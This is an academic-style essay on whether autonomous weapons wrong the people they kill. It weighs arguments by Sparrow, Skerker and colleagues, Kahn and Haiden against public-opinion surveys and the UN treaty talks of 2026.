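The repair has to distinguish robots from weapons that armies already accept, and it does this well for guns and missiles. When a soldier fires a gun, the soldier and not the gun targets the enemy, and a missile officer on a submarine can still grapple with the seriousness of what he is doing. Landmines are harder to distinguish from robots. If a mine targets the person who steps on it, then every mine breaches the contract. If the person who laid the mine targets whoever comes along, then an officer could equally target whoever her robot finds.

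Skerker and colleagues consider a related dilemma. A robot too simple to follow the rules of war is not an agent, so the officer who uses it does the killing. A robot sophisticated enough to follow them might seem to be a moral agent, to whom soldiers could give up their rights. They accept the first half. Oddly, this means an army could escape their objection by building a cruder robot, though other objections, about error, would then apply. They argue against the second half by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, misjudge the moral importance of something he has seen correctly, or judge correctly and react too late. A robot might break the rules less often than people do by avoiding the first and last kinds, without any moral understanding.

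This is a good reason to think that a machine could follow the rules without being a moral agent, but it does not show that the machine replaces the officer as the attacker. Michael Robillard argues that robots only carry out instructions that people wrote in advance, so the designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a reciprocal relation with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an enemy could justifiably attack a retired engineer for having designed an aircraft 30 years earlier. This reply addresses the claim about designers, but it also brings the argument back to the user, who is a duty-bearer.

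Conscripts raise a separate problem. Skerker and colleagues model only volunteers as accepting the contract, and set aside a more complex argument for including conscripts. If a conscript has given up no rights, an enemy rifleman who shoots him violates the same right as a commander who sends a robot to kill him. Perhaps the rifleman may shoot because the conscript threatens him, as Nagel would say, but then the permission comes from the threat rather than a contract, and the conscript poses the same threat to an army that fights back with robots.

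Revisionist just war theorists such as Jeff McMahan, who reject the moral equality of combatants, reach a similar result. They hold that soldiers can lose their right not to be attacked by fighting for an unjust cause, while soldiers who justly resist them keep theirs. On this view, a robot that kills a soldier fighting an unjust war may not violate his rights, and a robot that kills a soldier fighting a just war violates a right that a human enemy would violate too. Using a robot therefore doesn't make the kind of difference the contract describes.

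Skerker and colleagues say they want to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque, and they do not try to refute the revisionists. They say that people who believe in the moral equality of combatants will feel this way even if the belief is false, though one of the three admits to feeling no greater aversion to death by robot than to death by terrorist. They may be right about the psychology, but a false belief could explain the aversion without giving anyone a reason to act on it. Their claim to have found a genuine moral objection therefore still depends on the moral equality of combatants, which they do not defend.

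### A robot that behaves like a good soldier

Skerker and colleagues imagine a robot that acts exactly as a morally responsible agent would. They still think that no soldier could give up his rights to it. To grasp what another person's life means to him, they argue, one must first care about one's own, and people learn to do this by pursuing projects, failing at some of them and realising that they will die. A robot can do none of this, and it lacks even a sociopath's concern for his own life. They conclude that a robot and a human who made the same attack and accepted the same number of civilian deaths would not be performing the same action. In their view, an enemy would also wrong soldiers by sending an army of trained dogs, children or sadistic killers against them.

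Soldiers cede their rights to agents who can reason morally, whether or not those agents are human, so the exclusion might not apply to a machine that really could value its life and understand moral reasons. A summary of another argument from reciprocity, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, makes the stronger claim that machines could never share soldiers' duties, however far AI advances. That claim would make the objection permanent, but defending it requires a reason why no artificial agent could ever stand in an equal relation to a human one. Skerker and colleagues need to claim only that the weapons in question neither feel nor value anything.

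Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, takes nearly the opposite view. By his standard of basic respect, an action in a just war must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from noncombatants, not target noncombatants, and minimize incidental harm to them. A robot meets this standard if it does what a responsible combatant would do, regardless of its internal states.

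Kahn tests the idea on an officer who must capture a position in a just war. In his first case, the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but highly accurate robots would not. Kahn thinks she may use the robots. In the second case, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of noncombatants, so he thinks she must use them. In the third, she has another company that would probably obey the rules, but the robots would be even more accurate. Kahn concludes that she must still use the robots, unless something else counts against it.

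He also considers whether killing by robot expresses contempt. Few people would mind if a university sent a robot to exterminate disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building, and perhaps an army that sends one against soldiers treats them like vermin. Kahn grants this for the sake of argument, but ranks the wrong below violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, which seriously damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. He thinks that failing to protect civilians when one could is most likely such a violation, but that contempt for a combatant is not, because the attitude does not itself stop the combatant from living a self-directed life. Since preventing basic violations has almost absolute priority, the officer in the first case must use the robots despite the contempt.

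Kahn's ranking is plausible if the only extra wrong in killing by robot is the attitude it expresses. It is weaker against the martial contract argument. If Skerker and colleagues are right, the robot's commander kills a soldier who still has his right not to be attacked. The killing would then violate that right and end the soldier's ability to live a self-directed life, which looks like a basic violation by Kahn's own test. Kahn would have to weigh the enemy soldiers' rights against the civilians' safety, and could not simply put the civilians first.

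His third case also needs a broader priority rule than the first. Kahn states the rule for someone who can ensure that a person does not suffer a basic violation, but the robots only make such violations less likely, and the soldiers would probably commit none. If the rule covered reductions in risk, a very small gain in accuracy would outweigh any amount of contempt towards combatants. The Montreal summary admits that it is hard to stand on principle if robots would reduce casualties by even 10%, but replies that military strategy causes most unlawful deaths, so armies can save lives by changing it. They could do that and use robots as well, so a ban would still lead to some avoidable deaths, though fewer than if strategy stayed the same.

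Kahn and Sparrow disagree less about the first case than their conclusions suggest. Sparrow could agree that the officer should send the robots if the alternative is a massacre, and still hold that she wrongs the enemy soldiers they kill. He and Kahn disagree most clearly about the third case, in which the human company would probably obey the rules and the robots would be only slightly more accurate. Kahn would require her to send the robots, while Sparrow has good reason to favor sending the soldiers.

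## Can public revulsion make a weapon disrespectful?

In his second argument, Sparrow grants that the robot is only a tool, that the officer who launches it is the killer, and that she may even have an interpersonal relation with the people it kills. He argues that this relation would still be disrespectful because of what sending a robot to kill someone expresses.

Sparrow starts from a note in *War and Massacre* in which Nagel allows that convention plays a part in what respect requires. By a convention, Sparrow means a shared social understanding of what counts as respectful treatment, not a treaty or formal rule. For example, conventions partly settle what counts as humane treatment of a prisoner, and some limits on how armies treat their enemies have moral force simply because people widely accept them. Sparrow then cites a survey that found a lot of hostility to robots that kill. He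 thinks the most plausible explanation is that most people already feel strongly that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of a human life, because it treats people "like vermin". If so, an officer who launches the weapon expresses disrespect for its victims, presumably whatever she privately feels about them.

### Corpses and missiles

Sparrow compares killing by robot with mutilating corpses. Under the rules of war, soldiers may kill an enemy in ways that leave him bleeding to death in the mud, but they commit a war crime if they cut up his corpse. The dead man cannot suffer, so a rule against unnecessary suffering does not explain this. Sparrow thinks mutilation is wrong because it expresses contempt for the man's humanity. What counts as mutilation is conventional and may change over time, but he thinks the duty to treat even an enemy's corpse with respect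 is deeper and much harder to revise.

The example shows that someone can wrong an enemy without hurting him, by doing something with a conventional meaning. But mutilation rarely has a military use, so armies lose little by giving it up, whereas a robot may win a battle or save the soldiers it replaces. Soldiers who mutilate a body also usually mean to show contempt, while an officer may send a robot because it is the quickest way to destroy a target. This difference in intent matters less than it seems, because an officer who knows how people regard killing by robot cannot plead ignorance. A tourist who insults his hosts with a gesture he believes is friendly can, and they will probably forgive him when they learn of his mistake.

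This route also lets Sparrow answer the puzzle about the two identical missiles. In military terms, a robot that carries a Hellfire missile is a platform, and the missile is the weapon. Sparrow replies that if the robot is the officer's means of killing, it is also her weapon, so she launches a robot rather than a Hellfire. The means of killing therefore differ even though the wounds are the same.

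This reply explains how the two deaths could differ morally, but it also applies to remotely piloted drones, since an officer who orders a drone strike uses the drone as her means of killing too. If revulsion were enough to make a weapon disrespectful, the disgust that Nagel noticed at those drones might make them disrespectful. To keep his objection specific to autonomous weapons, Sparrow would have to show that this disgust has a different source, such as the pilot's complete safety.

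### Making a weapon evil in itself by treaty

Sparrow sees the campaign to ban autonomous weapons as an attempt to write this moral objection into international law. He wants states to recognise the weapons as mala in se, or evil in themselves. In a note, he suggests a legal basis in the Martens clause, a provision of the Hague Convention that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". Some critics call a ban premature because nobody yet knows whether the weapons would behave better or worse than existing ones. Sparrow answers that he objects to the use of robots whatever its effects, so battlefield results would not resolve his objection.

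Philosophers often defend the category of mala in se by arguing that nobody could use certain weapons in a way that satisfies distinction and proportionality. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* Sparrow rejects this defence. He argues that armies use weapons in more varied settings than it allows for, such as fenced minefields, and that it makes the category redundant, since the two principles would already forbid anything in it. He finds the argument that some weapons cause disproportionate suffering more persuasive, but he thinks it is also weak, given how much suffering permitted weapons cause.

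Skerker and colleagues think suffering does explain the category. Starvation, poison gas, biological warfare, flamethrowers and napalm are all cruel to their victims, and so fit Nagel's complaint about weapons that attack the man rather than the soldier. A robot could kill as quickly as a rifleman does, so they conclude that it does not belong in the category. Robots would be unusual members, but the mutilation of corpses shows that an enemy can be disrespected without gratuitous suffering, so the objection does not refute Sparrow. Skerker and colleagues also doubt his evidence. They think surveys of public feeling must be examined critically before anyone treats them as decisive, though they do not dismiss them as irrelevant.

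Using a treaty to place a weapon in this category also seems odd, because a weapon that is evil in itself should be evil before any law forbids it. Sparrow admits that this is unsettling, but replies that people have always argued about which weapons belong in the category, and that many once thought chemical weapons were legitimate. He compares the campaign against robots with the campaigns against chemical weapons at the beginning of the twentieth century and cluster munitions in the 1990s. If the campaign against robots succeeds, he says, we will think that it led people to recognise truths about these weapons that already held before the ban.

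Sparrow could be right about this, because the treaty would only record a convention that already existed. But a convention depends on what people think. He notes that people lost their revulsion at artillery and submarines as those weapons became familiar. By his argument, submarines may once have been evil in themselves and then stopped being so, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of the phrase. It might be better to call the robot disrespectful given present attitudes. That could still be a reason to ban it, but a less permanent one.

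### Does revulsion need a good reason?

Jenkins and Purves, in their 2016 reply to Sparrow, accept that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they argue that many things sway public opinion and only some of them relate to the moral truth. They think ethicists should not settle the question by public opinion, especially when there is no robust moral difference between robots and the weapons armies already use.

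Another critic of Sparrow tests this demand for sound reasons with two cases. In the first, a nation at war begs its enemy to fight only with soldiers of northern European descent, because its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents. The enemy has no reason to comply, because the request is racist. In the second, a nation believes that copper is impure and contaminates the soul, and asks its enemy to use bullets without copper. If copper-free bullets work equally well, the enemy seems to have some reason to use them, even if the belief is superstition.

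So a convention can matter even when nobody can justify it, at least if it isn't objectionable. The aversion to robots is more like the aversion to copper, since a request to be killed only by people does not demean anyone. Jenkins and Purves therefore ask too much if they think a convention must rest on sound moral reasoning to count at all.

The inventor of the two cases nevertheless thinks that this reason is weak. Many duties rest on basic respect for persons, but following a convention shows only symbolic respect, which often has to give way when lives are at risk. Even where custom forbids touching a stranger with the left hand, a rescuer may use both hands to pull her from a burning car. An army may also use copper bullets if they will end the war sooner and with much less suffering. On this view, public revulsion gives an army some reason not to use robots, but the lives that robots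 might save can easily outweigh it.

But this criticism changes who is disrespected. On the critic's account, people who flout a convention disrespect those who hold it, by implying that their feelings are unimportant. Sparrow argues that using the robot disrespects the people it kills. This difference is hard to see in the copper case, because the people who object to copper are also the people being shot. It is clearer if an enemy soldier doesn't mind being killed by a robot but the public in the attacking country is horrified by the idea. The critic would then have to say that the attacking army disrespects its own public, while Sparrow would say that it disrespects the soldier, just as it would by mutilating his corpse, even if he had never cared what happened to his body.

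Expressing contempt for a man while killing him could be a grave wrong, whereas ignoring onlookers' feelings is usually a minor one. A signal can be conventional and still matter. Spitting in someone's face, for example, is a serious insult even though it is insulting partly by convention. So the critic has not shown that Sparrow's reason is weak merely by showing that it concerns symbols.

The critic is still right that lives can outweigh symbolic respect, and Sparrow agrees when enough lives are at stake. They may disagree only about how many is enough. If a commander frightened a garrison into surrendering by displaying the mutilated bodies of its comrades, and so avoided a battle that would have killed thirty people, many of us would still condemn him. This suggests that some duties of symbolic respect hold even when keeping them leads to considerable loss of life. It is much less clear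 that we would condemn a commander who saved the same thirty people by sending a robot.

### What does sending a robot express?

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, questions whether killing by robot must express disrespect. He thinks people find autonomous weapons abhorrent because a being without consciousness decides to kill a conscious one, whose life it cannot appreciate. He compares this with a newspaper that sends someone with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. Haiden thinks the newspaper wrongs the pianist even if the reviewer does her job earnestly. Yet the pianist might welcome her if she has many readers, will enjoy the evening anyway and can help his career. The newspaper's choice can therefore express different things, depending on which aspect of it one considers.

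Haiden sees a similar ambiguity in air strikes during humanitarian interventions. The strikes keep the intervening soldiers safe but endanger civilians on the ground, so they show a government's concern for its own troops while undermining its claim to value everyone equally. Robots might likewise express disrespect for the people they target but also, if they made war less cruel, some concern for human dignity. He concludes that we should settle which acts express respect for conscious beings before arguing about whether robots violate their dignity.

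Sparrow could reply that conventions exist to settle such ambiguities. Soldiers know what a salute means, for example, although the gesture could mean many things. This reply works only if people already share an understanding of what it means to send a robot to kill, and that understanding might be easy to change. Haiden suggests, in answer to a different worry, that governments could count and evaluate every death caused by a robot and require the people who launched it to justify their decision. If armies did this routinely, the public might stop associating robots with the extermination of vermin.

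### The survey evidence

Sparrow relies on a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In it, 39% of respondents strongly opposed weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions without humans, and 16% somewhat opposed them. Together they form a majority, but since fewer than half of respondents were strongly opposed, the survey does not show that most people feel strongly about the matter. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reported that opposition was highest among troops on active duty. That helps Sparrow, since soldiers have good reason to know the conventions of war and are the people enemy robots would target.

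The survey had no question about why people objected. Some may have feared malfunctions, and others may have been pacifists. The political scientist Michael Horowitz also notes, in a 2016 Duck of Minerva blog post titled *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, that questions about autonomous weapons mix people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons, so someone who dislikes all weapons will seem to object to autonomy.

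Opponents of the weapons did give reasons in a 2021 international survey for Human Rights Watch. Of all respondents, 41.9% strongly opposed the weapons and 19.4% somewhat opposed them. Among these opponents, 66.2% (about 41% of everyone surveyed) said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is better evidence of a moral objection, though not necessarily one about respect for the enemy. Most of these people probably also think killing by machine would be wrong whatever the public felt. They could still be sustaining a convention, as people do when they follow manners they have never thought about. But if they object because they believe no one decides who dies when a machine kills, the convention depends on the intuition behind Sparrow's first route, and the convention might weaken if they came to see the robot as a tool.

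Experiments can test how firm the opposition is by changing the description of the weapon. Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were much more willing to support autonomous weapons that would protect US forces. Carpenter disputed the study in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), and Horowitz denied that the study was biased in the weapons' favour.

In a later experiment that bears more directly on respect, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka varied what people read about accidents, responsibility and the indignity of automated killing. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, opinion quickly turned in favour of autonomous weapons when people read that these were less likely to misidentify targets than weapons with human operators. Mentioning the indignity had little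 effect on opposition.

The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Support was higher in China than in the other three. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

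These results count against Sparrow's interpretation. If most people regarded killing by robot as they regard mutilating corpses, it would be hard to explain why better target recognition won them over so quickly. Sparrow could answer that people who already had the indignity in mind would not respond to a reminder of it. They might also support a robot that spared civilians while believing that it wronged the soldiers it killed, which is close to his own position. But then they must think the wrong is fairly easy to outweigh. The finding about the enemy's identity is harder to interpret. People might ignore the enemy's identity because they think every enemy deserves respect, or because they are not thinking about the enemy at all.

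### If people get used to the weapons

Sparrow concedes in a note that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to the weapons and lose their revulsion, and his argument would then no longer hold. He doubts that familiarity with robots in civilian life would have the same effect, and suspects it would make people angrier about robots killing humans, because they would want to preserve a distinction between "us" and "them". His concession awkwardly implies that an army could stop wronging its enemies by using robots so often that nobody minded any more. He could reply that the earlier victims were still wronged, and that this gives states a reason to agree on a ban before the public gets used to the weapons.

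The public has had little chance so far to get used to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Russia's Lancet, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Israel's Harpy among those that use AI in critical functions, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have seen only limited use in war. Midway through a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that this was because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Since any one country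 could block the text, this outcome does not show that the objection to the weapons has faded. The 98 governments may not share Sparrow's reason for a ban, however, since a state may want one because it fears the weapons' errors or its rivals' lead in building them.
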